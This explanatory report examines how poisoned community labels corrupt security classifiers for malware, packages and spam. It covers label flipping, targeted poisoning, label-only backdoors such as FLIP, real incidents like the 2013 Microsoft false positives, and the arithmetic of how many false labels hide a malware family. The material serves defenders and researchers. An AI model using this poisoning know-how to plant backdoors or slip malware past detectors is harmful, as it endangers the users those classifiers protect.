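# Poisoned community labels in security classifiers, and the defences against them

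## How do community labels reach a security classifier, and what could a malicious contributor want?

A security classifier is a trained model that labels an item (a file, a link, a software package, a prompt typed into a chatbot) as safe or malicious. Training derives its rules from thousands or millions of labelled past examples, many of which come from outsiders: users who report suspicious files, volunteers who keep lists of malicious packages, and companies that trade the malicious items they have detected. Anyone who supplies examples can supply wrong ones and so change what the classifier blocks or lets through. Researchers call this data poisoning. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Work on poisoning spam filters followed in 2008.

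### One submission, from contributor to release

Siftpack is a fictional open-source project whose classifier examines packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which Python programmers install shared code. Its three volunteer maintainers have the authority to accept submissions and release the classifier. Anyone else who sends them material is a contributor.

A contributor finds a package that copies saved passwords to a remote server during installation. She sends Siftpack the package, called the sample, with the label "malicious". Siftpack stores both in a public repository, next to her account name and the date. Once a maintainer accepts the pair, it joins the training set, the labelled samples used to train the next model. Siftpack's training set holds 20,000 packages, half of them malicious.

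A script then turns every package into a row of numbers, its features. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MalGuard*, built a PyPI classifier on about this scale and used 132 features, which record whether the code opens files, starts processes, contacts the network, encodes or decodes data, installs further packages or reads system settings. Training looks for a formula that turns those features into a score s between 0 and 1, high for malicious packages and low for safe ones. Write y = 1 for the label "malicious" and y = 0 for "safe". A common method then picks the formula that makes this sum, taken over the whole training set, as small as possible:

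−Σ [ y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s) ]

A package labeled "malicious" adds a large penalty to the sum if its score is near 0, as does one labeled "safe" if its score is near 1, whether or not the label is correct.

Next the maintainers choose a threshold, say 0.6. Packages that score 0.6 or more get the verdict "malicious". The decision boundary is the line in feature space where the score equals the threshold. A safe package on the wrong side of it is a false positive, and a malicious package on the wrong side is a false negative. Recall is the share of malicious packages that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe packages that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

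The threshold deserves more attention than it usually gets, because poisoned labels can do harm by raising it. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, trained a classifier for Windows programs with a threshold of 0.597. It caught 947 of every 1,000 malicious files and flagged 32 of every 1,000 safe ones. They then added disguised malware labelled "safe", 2.85 per cent by their count, and retrained. The threshold rose to 0.794, and the new model caught 860 of every 1,000 malicious files and flagged 9 of every 1,000 safe ones. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores rank malicious files above safe ones across all thresholds, barely changed, from 0.9922 to 0.9918, so most of the lost recall came with the higher threshold. The threshold probably rose because malware labelled "safe" still scores high, and anyone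 who wants few false positives must then set the threshold above those scores. The study is preliminary and used 12,500 files.

After the threshold step, Siftpack publishes the model, and users' tools download it and use it until the next round a month later, when the maintainers retrain on everything that has arrived since. Commercial firms follow a similar process on a larger scale. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, describe companies that acquire labelled files from threat-intelligence platforms, where anybody can upload, and mix them with a small vetted collection of their own. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) models a defender who inspects by hand only the new samples that deviate most from the old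 ones. Recent files from third-party platforms, including the attacker's samples, also enter the training data.

### Why projects accept labels from strangers

A classifier that stops receiving new samples quickly gets worse at detecting new malware. Gao and colleagues trained several classifiers on malicious packages from 2021 and 2022 and tested them on later ones. XGBoost, a widely used type, had a recall of 80.3 per cent on packages from the training period, 59.0 per cent on those from 2023 and 53.4 per cent on those from 2024. This is usually called concept drift. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, attributes it to malware authors testing early versions on public scanners and editing the code until nothing flags it. The standard remedy in malware detection is to have experts periodically label new samples and to retrain the classifier.

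Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, found an even steeper decline on npm, the registry for JavaScript. One machine-learning detector fell from 87.15 per cent to 39.49 per cent between 2021 and 2023. They dispute the usual explanation and argue that npm malware became simpler over those years, until its code was statistically hard to tell from that of ordinary packages. Under either explanation, the old boundary stops working and somebody has to find new examples.

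Few teams find many malicious packages on their own. In *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) merged records of more than 23,000 malicious packages from ten sources, including security companies, academic collections and blogs, and 80 per cent of the packages appeared in only one source. For more than 60 per cent, the team could recover a name and version but no code, because registries delete malicious packages quickly. PyPI (2025) processed over 2,000 malware reports that year and handled 66 per cent of them within four hours. Fast removal is good for users, but it also means that a contributor who saved a copy in time has something Siftpack may be unable to get anywhere else. Severi and colleagues point out that vendors also need outside uploads of safe software, because it varies so much, with custom builds, old versions and different compilers,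 and that good detection takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files.

Nobody can check all these labels by hand. Guo and colleagues had three experts review 7,787 npm packages that public sources listed as malicious. The experts looked only at the passages that two scanning tools had marked, and still needed about 287 hours. They threw out 1,367 packages, or 18 per cent, as wrongly labelled. Nothing suggests that an attacker planted those errors. But a project with that many errors in its data can't treat every wrong label as a sign of malice, so a malicious contributor can pass off false labels as honest mistakes.

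### How much of the data an attacker needs

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. Researchers count it either per target or in total. If 12 of Siftpack's 20,000 samples are poisoned and all 12 aim at one package, the rate is 0.06 per cent per target. An attacker who targets ten packages this way needs 120 samples, or 0.6 per cent in total. Even a clearly stated rate is a poor basis for comparing experiments. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found that an attack on an image classifier at a fixed percentage can still depend strongly on dataset size for its success.

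Suppose Siftpack holds a group of near-identical packages, n labelled "malicious" and k labelled "safe", and training could set this group's score independently of other scores. The group's part of the sum above is −n ln s − k ln(1 − s), which is smallest at s = n / (n + k). With three honest reports and three false ones, the score is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.6, and the whole group passes as safe. With 300 honest reports, the attacker would need 201 false ones. These numbers don't depend on the size of the rest of the training set.

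Real classifiers can't score each group separately, because all packages share the same formula, so the true numbers differ. Severi and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. Poisoned samples form a dense patch, and the decision boundary shifts most easily to accommodate it where few other samples lie nearby or the model's confidence is low. A new malware campaign starts in a region with few other samples, and its author is best placed to submit the first labels for it.

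### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning and evasion can both leave malware in circulation with a "safe" verdict, but NIST separates them by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker rewrites a malicious package until the released classifier scores it below 0.6, without changing the classifier. Poisoning happens during training and changes the classifier, so the attacker may not need to alter the malicious package at all. The simplest form of poisoning is a label flip, in which the attacker labels a safe item malicious or a malicious item safe without changing the item.

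*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "evasion" for poisoning that gets malware classified as safe, and "defamation" for poisoning that gets legitimate software classified as malicious. "Defamation" is a useful term, but "evasion" can be confused with attacks on a finished model.

### What the attacker wants

An availability attack makes the classifier worse on everything until people stop using it. In the 2008 work on spam filters that NIST cites, researchers added training messages labelled "spam" that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail, and the filter then blocked legitimate messages. A malware author benefits when annoyed users switch the filter off, and a competing vendor might want the same result. A flood of false negatives would make Siftpack equally worthless, though people would take longer to notice. The method's weakness is that the damage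 usually shows up in the accuracy figures that maintainers compute anyway.

A targeted attack changes the classifier's verdict on chosen items and leaves its other verdicts unchanged. Someone distributing a password stealer, for example, would want the classifier to pass it as safe. This harms whoever runs the classifier and the users it protects. An attacker may instead want the classifier to flag legitimate software as malicious, which harms the software's developer or vendor as well as its users. A rival publisher could gain from this, as could an extortionist who offers to remove the warning. Yang and colleagues assume that in both cases the attacker tries to preserve the model's overall accuracy so that validation reveals nothing unusual.

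A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the classifier return the verdict the attacker wants whenever a chosen feature, the trigger, is present. Severi and colleagues put an inconspicuous pattern into safe programs, let those programs enter the training data with the correct label, and then added the same pattern to malware. This takes more initial work than ordinary evasion, but the attacker can reuse one trigger to get many different pieces of malware past the classifier, which suits a group that releases new malware every week. The attacker must control both some of the training data and the item classified later. Defamation by backdoor is therefore awkward, because the victim's software would already have to contain the trigger, such as a library that few other packages use.

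### What the attacker controls and knows

How much of this is possible depends on which parts of a submission the attacker can set:

- The label only. If Siftpack let users vote on packages that other people had uploaded, a dishonest voter could flip labels without supplying any code.
- The sample only. The contributor uploads a file and someone else assigns the label, often a set of antivirus engines. NIST calls poisoning under this restriction clean-label.
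- Both, as in Siftpack's normal procedure. This is the easiest position for the attacker, and NIST regards label flipping as an effective targeted attack for anyone who holds it.
- A model update. In federated learning the participants keep their data, train on their own machines and send changes to the model to a server that combines them. A dishonest participant can send any numbers at all, whether or not they come from real samples.

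Attackers can alter samples less freely in security than in image recognition, because changing the wrong bytes stops a program from running, while a picture remains usable with a few odd pixels. Severi and colleagues therefore include a constrained attacker, who may alter only certain features and must keep the program working.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey by Cinà and colleagues whose framework inspired NIST's, groups attacks by what the attacker knows about the training data, the model and the items the model will later classify. An attack is white-box if the attacker has full knowledge, black-box if they have little or none, and gray-box in between. Attackers who lack the real model commonly build a substitute, design their samples against it and hope the samples also work on the real one. Dolejš and colleagues did this with public data, assuming that attacker and defender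 extract roughly the same features.

White-box access, which researchers often treat as a worst case for testing, is close to normal for an open project. Siftpack publishes its code, training set and model, so an attacker can privately retrain the classifier with the planned poison included and see the result before submitting anything. Closing the project would prevent this trial run, but a contributor can flip labels without any inside knowledge.

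### Where the defences sit

Isaac and Reno (2023), in *AI Product Security*, a primer for developers, rate the risk of poisoning higher wherever a project has little control over data collection, and name crowdsourcing and federated learning as examples. Four main defences try to win some of that control back:

- Signed submissions carry a cryptographic signature, with which maintainers can check which key sent a sample and that nobody altered it on the way.
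- A staging area keeps submissions out of the training set until a maintainer has reviewed them.
- Checks against the current model compare each new label with the verdict of the classifier already in use and hold back the ones that disagree.
- Influence limits cap how far the samples of any one contributor can move the next model.

Some propose federated learning as a fifth defence. It changes how labels reach the classifier because the samples never go to the maintainers, so they can't open a package to check a label that looks wrong.

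## Has anyone tried this on a real system?

Yes. Spammers have sent webmail providers false "not spam" reports in bulk, and in 2013 somebody tricked Microsoft's antivirus software into blocking a legitimate printer installer. Two other well-known cases have weaker evidence: an unproven accusation against Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, and a database entry that cites no sources. None of these accounts measures how much worse a trained classifier became.

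### False votes on spam

Webmail filters learn from users who mark messages as spam or "not spam". A spammer who controls enough accounts can flip labels by having them all report his own messages as "not spam". Google has seen this happen to Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large attempts to skew the filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, and wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try it. The reports passed through Google's own systems, so there is little reason to doubt that the attempts took place. Bursztein gives no figure for extra spam delivered or for any change in the filter's accuracy, so the effect of the attempts is unknown.

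The tactic was already old by then. In June 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut man, alleging that phony accounts had marked his companies' messages as "not spam" (Virus Bulletin, *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter*, 2010). A year later, in *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) reported that spammers were doing the same thing through hijacked accounts, which belong to real people and so probably look more trustworthy than new ones. They call this a vote gaming attack and explain that it lets the spammer's servers keep sending for longer because the filter classifies their mail as legitimate.

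Volunteer projects may attract the same behaviour. Virus Bulletin (2006) described SpamOrHam, a site where visitors voted on whether emails were spam. The site discarded votes with forged form data, and its error logs contained some possible attempts at subversion.

### Clean files that looked infected

The best-documented damage comes from Microsoft's case in 2013. Its automated system collected samples from customers and other companies, then labelled them using its own analysis and other vendors' verdicts. It then wrote signatures, which are patterns that customers' antivirus programs search for.

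On 6 March 2013, someone fed this system hundreds of clean files with fragments of antivirus detection patterns inserted into them. The system classified the doctored files as malicious and built signatures from their clean parts, which also appeared in genuine programs. The next day it released three wrong detections, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) lists the wrongly detected programs as an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small file utility. Microsoft, where Jia and Batchelder worked, corrected the mistake within eight hours.

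The attacker used label spoofing, which means altering an item so that an automatic labeller gets it wrong. This meant the attacker never had to send Microsoft a false label. Automatically written signatures produced the wrong verdicts, so the case is better evidence of how false labels spread through an industry than of what a trained classifier learns from them.

Poisoned labels spread easily. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports about 300 doctored clean files between 6 March and 12 April, and about 2,000 junk files from 29 April onwards. Microsoft had never seen any of them in ordinary circulation. The sender uploaded them anonymously through the Tor network to VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files with many antivirus engines and shares the results with security companies. Many vendors passed the files on to one another and wrote signatures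 for them. A partner that copied a signature got a false positive too.

The sender's motive is unknown. Batchelder and Jia assumed that somebody was probing the automation for weak points, and warned that the next step would be an attack on a specific company's software. They searched three months of records for a trial run of such an attack and found six suspicious events, none of them conclusive.

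Other companies had similar trouble. In iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a reprint of a 2015 Reuters article, AVG's former chief technology officer describes waves of bad samples, usually four a year, over about four years, ending in early 2013. Avast found doctored network drivers in several language versions, and its chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who were toying with the industry for fun. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, because he cared more about fixing a system that relied on trust.

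### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

*Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), a Reuters article as reprinted by iTnews, is based on the accounts of two anonymous former Kaspersky employees. They said that the company had secretly worked for more than ten years to make rivals' products flag clean files, with a peak between 2009 and 2013. They also said that the co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller firms that he thought were copying his software. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident.

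Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the story false and its sources disgruntled. It also said it had been a victim in 2012, when an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false positives. Two weeks after the first article, Reuters' *Kaspersky allegedly threatened to 'rub out' rival, email claims* (2015) described emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky allegedly urged his lieutenants to attack AVG. Former employees said he wanted them to trick AVG's software into false positives. In a second statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails "may not be legitimate". If authentic, they would be evidence of intent, but not of whether anyone acted on it.

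The company does admit to a 2010 experiment, which it made public. According to Reuters, it created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies were flagging them. In its own statement, Kaspersky Lab puts the number of files at 20 and says they were useless to anyone and so could not cause real false positives. Either way, the experiment is firmer evidence than the accusation. A false label from a respected source spread to other vendors within days, apparently because they trusted it without examining the files.

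Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, got a similar result without any false label. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, that his company had once sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them, and a week later half the products did.

Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had sabotaged anyone. He also argued that a vendor that analyses every file itself can never be fooled this way. Microsoft's experience casts some doubt on that second claim. Its defences against false positives included large lists of known clean files and checks on new signatures, yet it still blocked a printer installer. However, it also gave weight to other vendors' verdicts.

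### The VirusTotal entry in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), an American non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning" as a real incident rather than an exercise by researchers. The antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks files and demands payment. Many samples had reached a virus-sharing platform within a short time. Their code was 74 to 98 per cent similar, and they all had the same compilation time. McAfee's researchers found that someone had used a tool that automatically rewrites code to turn one original program into many variants. Most of the variants would not run, yet several vendors began to classify them as that ransomware.

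MITRE goes further, stating that the variants poisoned the data used to train machine-learning models to recognise the family. The entry names no model, reports no change in detection rates and lists no references. It gives the culprit as unknown and the date only as 2020. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, carries the same description, so it adds no independent confirmation. The entry also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that a malware author was testing many new versions on a public scanner, which could leave much the same traces. McAfee's observations are good evidence that vendors labelled broken files as working ransomware, but they don't establish that anyone meant to poison a classifier.

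### Telling a false report from a mistake

Honest errors are common, and a wrong label looks the same whether it was sent by mistake or on purpose. Fastmail's *What if "This is spam" really isn't?* reassures people who have reported a legitimate message by accident that most internet providers look for several reports. The npm labels that Guo and colleagues threw out were apparently mistakes too.

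In the cases above, investigators judged intent from the circumstances. The doctored files in Microsoft's case contained antivirus patterns that no printer installer needs, and nobody had seen them in ordinary use. Google saw large numbers of reports about spam. A single false report about a Python package offers few such clues. OpenSourceMalware, a community database of malicious open-source packages, tells contributors that it displays their false positives on their profiles. This makes repeated errors visible, but a profile may not show whether the reporter was careless or hostile, and a new account has no past errors to display.

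Not every deliberately false label is an attack. In 2010, Kaspersky Lab knowingly mislabelled samples, and it later gave them to journalists to test.

### Why so few cases are public

Companies have little to gain from announcing that outsiders corrupted their data. Batchelder and Jia list financial and brand damage among the risks of these attacks. Kaspersky Lab says leading vendors discussed the 2012 incidents at a private meeting in October 2013, during the Berlin conference where Microsoft gave its talk. Microsoft spoke publicly about an error that hundreds of thousands of customers had already experienced.

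Many victims would also never find out, because a password stealer with a "safe" verdict, unlike a broken printer, gives no obvious sign of a problem. The usual accuracy figures don't help much either. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2019) tested backdoors on EMBER, a public malware dataset, and found that the poisoned examples did not significantly change the classifier's baseline performance. If Siftpack keeps 2,000 packages aside for testing, one malicious package that gets past the classifier lowers the measured accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, and only if it is in the test set.

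Worse, if Siftpack draws its test set from the same submissions, the set may include the package with the attacker's false label, and the wrong verdict would then count as correct. Something similar happened in 2013. Batchelder and Jia report that two of the crafted files turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. A product that correctly did not flag those files would presumably have lost marks.

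So a lack of reports says little about how many attacks take place. Suppose a maintainer gives even odds that someone poisoned a certain project last year, and thinks that a victim would notice and publish in one case out of ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack after a year without any report is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

The silence should lower her estimate from 50 to 47 per cent. If victims published nine times out of ten, the same silence would lower it to 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with any others, silence would still be weaker evidence when victims notice and publish less often.

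Under the formula, a lack of known cases also can't raise the estimate, so it is no sign that attackers are hiding well. Poisoning may really be rare, because malware authors usually have an easier option. Bursztein describes underground services that test a file against antivirus products, or disguise it until those products no longer detect it, with a warranty. Someone who can buy that today has little reason to feed false labels to a classifier and wait for the next retraining. Spammers, by contrast, already control large numbers of accounts and can cast false votes with almost no effort, which may be why the clearest examples of deliberate label flips come from spam filters.

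## How much harm can wrong labels do?

Wrong labels scattered at random through a large training set usually do modest harm, but a few hundred wrong labels about one kind of item can reverse the classifier's verdict on that kind and leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged. Arithmetic explains most of the difference. The experimental results are mostly consistent with this, although several of the experiments have flaws that make their most striking numbers hard to trust.

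### Random flips

Take a group of packages with nearly the same features, and let p be the true probability that a package in the group is malicious. Somebody now flips a share r of all labels at random, in both directions. A malicious package keeps its label with probability 1 − r, and a safe one becomes "malicious" with probability r. The share of "malicious" labels in the group is then

(1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = (1 − 2r)p + r

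With p = 0.9 and r = 0.2, this comes to 0.74. With p = 0.5, it comes to 0.5 whatever r is. As long as r is below one half, every group stays on the same side of 0.5, so a classifier that learned these shares exactly and used a threshold of 0.5 would give the same verdicts as before. At other thresholds, verdicts can change. With r = 0.2, only groups with a p of at least 0.667 still reach Siftpack's threshold of 0.6.

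Flips in one direction do more damage than flips in both. If someone flips a share r of the malicious labels and leaves the safe ones alone, the share of "malicious" labels falls to (1 − r)p. At r = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags an item only if its p is above 0.625, so items between 0.5 and 0.625 now pass as safe. One-way flipping also takes fewer flips: 2,000 in Siftpack's training set of 20,000 packages, half of them malicious, compared with 4,000 for two-way flipping at the same r. A maintainer who knew r could undo the shift by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, because the flips don't change the order of the scores, but she normally has no way of knowing r.

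Real classifiers estimate these shares from limited data, so random flips can do harm even when r is below one half. Suppose a group contains five labelled packages and p is 0.9. Without flips, "safe" labels form the majority about 1 time in 100. With r = 0.2, this rises to about 11 times in 100. In a group with several hundred packages, the chance is close to zero either way, so random flips mainly hurt verdicts on kinds of items that are still rare in the training set.

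Two studies flipped 10 and 20 per cent of all training labels at random and then measured accuracy on a test set. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) used small pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, with 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) used 216,352 Windows files. The models include logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), which both separate the classes with a flat boundary, and the random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

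| Study and data | Model | Accuracy without flips (%) | With 10% flipped | With 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusaqer, digits | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| | Linear SVM | 84.00 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| | Random forest | 94.75 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Khan and Abusaqer, clothing | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| | Linear SVM | 76.65 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
| | Random forest | 84.55 | 83.95 | 84.35 |
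| Aryal and colleagues, Windows files | Logistic regression | 92.33 | 83.26 | 77.58 |
| | Nearest neighbours | 97.42 | 86.59 | 82.15 |
| | Linear SVM | 92.03 | 66.99 | 75.39 |
| | Random forest | 83.65 | 80.13 | 72.80 |
| | Decision tree | 59.65 | 51.92 | 40.26 |

On the pictures, the random forest lost less than one percentage point and the linear models lost up to seven. These losses are small partly because there are ten classes and each flipped label was changed to one of the nine wrong digits at random. Even with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, about 80 per cent of the pictures of each digit were still labelled correctly, and only about 2 per cent were given any particular wrong label. A malware detector has only two labels, so all the flipped labels for a class change to the same wrong one.

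The malware figures are weak evidence, though they look much worse. Before any poisoning, the decision tree scored 99.96 per cent on its training data but 59.65 per cent on the test set. A detector that called every file malicious would score about 65 per cent on data with this mix of malicious and benign files. The SVM did better with 20 per cent of the labels flipped than with 10. The fall for logistic regression is also suspiciously close to what flipped test labels would produce. If the flips had affected the test labels and left the classifier unchanged, its measured accuracy with 10 per cent of labels flipped would be 0.9 × 92.33 + 0.1 × 7.67, or 83.9 per cent, and the table shows 83.3. At 20 per cent the same sum gives 75.4, against a reported 77.6. Aryal and colleagues state that they left the test data alone, so the match may be a coincidence. The best reason to cite the study now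 is probably that it was an early comparison of malware detectors under label flips.

In a third experiment, the random forest was the least robust of ten models. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, trained the models to sort 8,054 Windows malware samples into seven families. The random forest's accuracy fell almost in a straight line as they flipped more labels, whereas the SVM's hardly changed until they had flipped more than 60 per cent. This is possible with seven families because the correct label can still be the most common one. If 60 per cent of a family's labels go evenly to the other six, each of those gets 10 per cent and the correct one keeps 40. The paper describes the flips inconsistently, placing them in the test set in one passage and in the training data in another. Together, the studies give maintainers no good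 reason to prefer one type of model as a protection against wrong labels.

### A few hundred labels in one place

An attacker can concentrate false labels on one malware family instead of spreading them evenly. Suppose a larger project has 100,000 training samples, 200 of which belong to one malware family and have correct labels. The attacker adds 300 near-copies of that malware labelled "safe". These make up 0.3 per cent of the enlarged training set but 60 per cent of the labels in the family's region. The family's score drops from 1 to 200 / 500 = 0.4 by the formula n / (n + k) from the first section, so the whole family passes as safe.

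Random flips would have to change more than half of all labels, over 50,000, to push the same family below 0.5. Someone who could change labels already in the training set would need only 101 flips, all within the family.

Security products often use a high threshold because false alarms annoy users, but a high threshold makes malware easier to hide. Against 200 correct "malicious" labels, an attacker needs 201 false "safe" labels at a threshold of 0.5 and 30 at 0.871. A high threshold also makes defamation harder. Against 200 correct "safe" labels, the attacker needs 200 false "malicious" labels at 0.5 and 1,351 at 0.871. A project that raises its threshold to protect developers from false accusations therefore gives up some protection against hidden malware.

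Košťál and Jureček (2026) chose the figure of 0.871 in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* so that an existing classifier for Windows files would flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of safe files. They used automatic tools to alter real malware until classifiers missed it, and published tens of thousands of the altered files. They then trained new classifiers on ordinary files mixed with altered malware, varying the amount of altered malware and the share of it labelled "safe".

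In one of the two collections, a classifier trained without altered files missed 26.1 per cent of the altered malware in the test. When altered files labelled "safe" made up 0.5 per cent of the training data, it missed 92.8 per cent. Its F1 score on ordinary files, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.996 in both cases. The experiment is close to the example with 300 near-copies, since the same few tools produced both the poison and the malware in the test, but these are not pure label flips because the files had changed too.

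When 10 per cent of the added files had the wrong label, the classifier generally got better at catching altered malware. At 20 per cent it got worse for every amount of added files tested, even though most of the labels were still correct. The region formula would predict this if the retrained classifiers also used a threshold near 0.871, which lies between scores of 0.8 and 0.9. The paper doesn't give their threshold, so this explanation is a guess.

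Košťál and Jureček warn that this collection contains many similar files. The classifier trained on it without any poison caught only 27.5 per cent of the malware in their other, more varied collection. The classifier for the second collection missed 72.9 per cent of the altered malware before any poisoning, so an attacker had much less to gain. The jump from 26 to 93 per cent shows how much harm poison can do when the training data has little variety, and few projects should expect so large a change.

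The 2008 availability attack on spam filters, by Nelson and colleagues, also concentrated many false counts in each message. A filter that scores a message by its words keeps something like a separate count of "spam" and "not spam" for each word, so one long message of ordinary words, labelled as spam, adds a false "spam" to thousands of these counts. A malware author can't copy this directly, because a program that combined the features of thousands of ordinary programs would be hard to build and would stand out.

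### Why overall accuracy barely changes

Overall accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on each class, weighted by how common that class is in the test set. If a class makes up a share β of the test set and the classifier goes from getting all of it right to getting all of it wrong, overall accuracy falls by β. It can't fall further unless the attack also makes the classifier worse on other classes.

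The family in the example makes up 0.2 per cent of the correct data. A test set of 10,000 files with the same mix would contain 20 samples of it, so missing all of them would lower accuracy from, say, 97.0 to 96.8 per cent. If the maintainers draw a fresh test set for each release, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.17 points, so the drop would look like normal variation. Measuring recall for each family would reveal the loss at once, provided that somebody has sorted the malware into families and the test samples for this one have correct labels.

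*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) states this limit and illustrates it with a classifier that recognises vehicles by their sound. The dataset contained about 9,600 recordings from Melbourne intersections, 84 per cent of them cars and 2.7 per cent trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as "car", which is 0.5 per cent of the dataset but about 26 per cent of the 182 trucks in the training data. Averaged over three runs, the retrained classifier classified 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test set as cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6 per cent both before and after the relabelling.

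That last pair of figures is odd, because missing nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points if the original classifier had recognised them. A classifier that always answered "car" would score 84 per cent, so the original was not much better than that and may have missed most trucks already. In the results for larger attacks, one row also lists 192 flipped truck labels, although the training data contained only about 182 trucks. The experiment needs to be repeated to support the claim that 48 labels were enough to make a good classifier fail, but the limit on visible accuracy loss follows from arithmetic alone.

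In the same study, Dahme marked the 48 recordings with a trigger, a bright square in the picture of the sound that the classifier receives. The classifier misread 94.87 per cent of the trucks with or without the square. The backdoor had no effect because the wrong labels had already ruined the classifier's ability to recognise trucks.

### Choosing which labels to flip

In the examples so far, the attacker chooses a region and flips labels throughout it. An attacker can also calculate which individual labels most affect how the classifier labels one chosen item.

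In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of label changes that would make a linear classifier give a chosen item the verdict an attacker wants. They proved that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Their tool instead computes a lower and an upper bound on the minimum. In a set of about 1,400 handwritten zeros and fours, changing two labels was enough to change the verdict on one of the zeros. Averaged over all test items, the upper bound ranged from about 1 per cent of the training labels for the digits to about 31 per cent for a set of loan applications.

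The low numbers in that range mean that a suitable classifier exists, but ordinary training may not arrive at it. When the team flipped the labels their tool had chosen for the digits and retrained, the classifier gave the desired verdict for only 17 per cent of the targets. The high numbers overstate how many labels an attacker must change, because they include every training item that the classifier would get wrong anyway. For a set of 18,000 tweets, the tool listed 4,256 labels on average and nearly always succeeded. An older method, which needs to know the victim's model, listed 216 and succeeded about half the time. So for some data, changing roughly 1 per cent of the labels gives an attacker an even chance of controlling one verdict. Khan and Abusaqer's random flips, at twenty times that rate, lowered the accuracy of linear models by five to seven points but did not give anyone control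 over a particular verdict.

Carefully chosen wrong labels can even produce a backdoor. This normally requires altered samples, because the trigger has to appear in the training data for the classifier to learn it. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) did it by changing only the labels, with a method they call FLIP. The attacker first trains a private model that has an ordinary backdoor and records how its parameters change during training. The attacker then searches for labels that, when paired with the unaltered pictures, would change a model's parameters in nearly the same way, and submits the wrong labels that score highest in this search. A model trained on them behaves much like the private one.

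The FLIP attack changed 2 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The trained model then gave the attacker's answer for 99.4 per cent of pictures with the trigger, a faint wave pattern, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.8 points. No training picture contained the pattern.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a paper mainly about audits that search for flipped labels, Dey and Islam (2026) repeated the attack, changing 3 per cent of the labels. With the wave pattern, the attack succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time and accuracy fell from 92.6 to 89.5 per cent, close to the published result. With a second trigger, a small patch of strongly contrasting pixels, it succeeded 32.4 per cent of the time in a single run, against a published 99.9. This may be because Jha and colleagues put a patch in every corner,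 while Dey and Islam's patch covered nine pixels, the size of one corner patch. So far, near-perfect success has been shown only for particular triggers.

Dey and Islam also counted how many flipped labels came from each class. When the attack aimed to turn trucks into deer, 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels belonged to trucks, although the method doesn't require this. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of each class, so the attack mislabelled about a quarter of all trucks, nearly the same share as in the vehicle-sound study. The overall rate of 3 per cent sounds small mainly because it is averaged over all ten classes.

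### Flipped labels in a replay buffer

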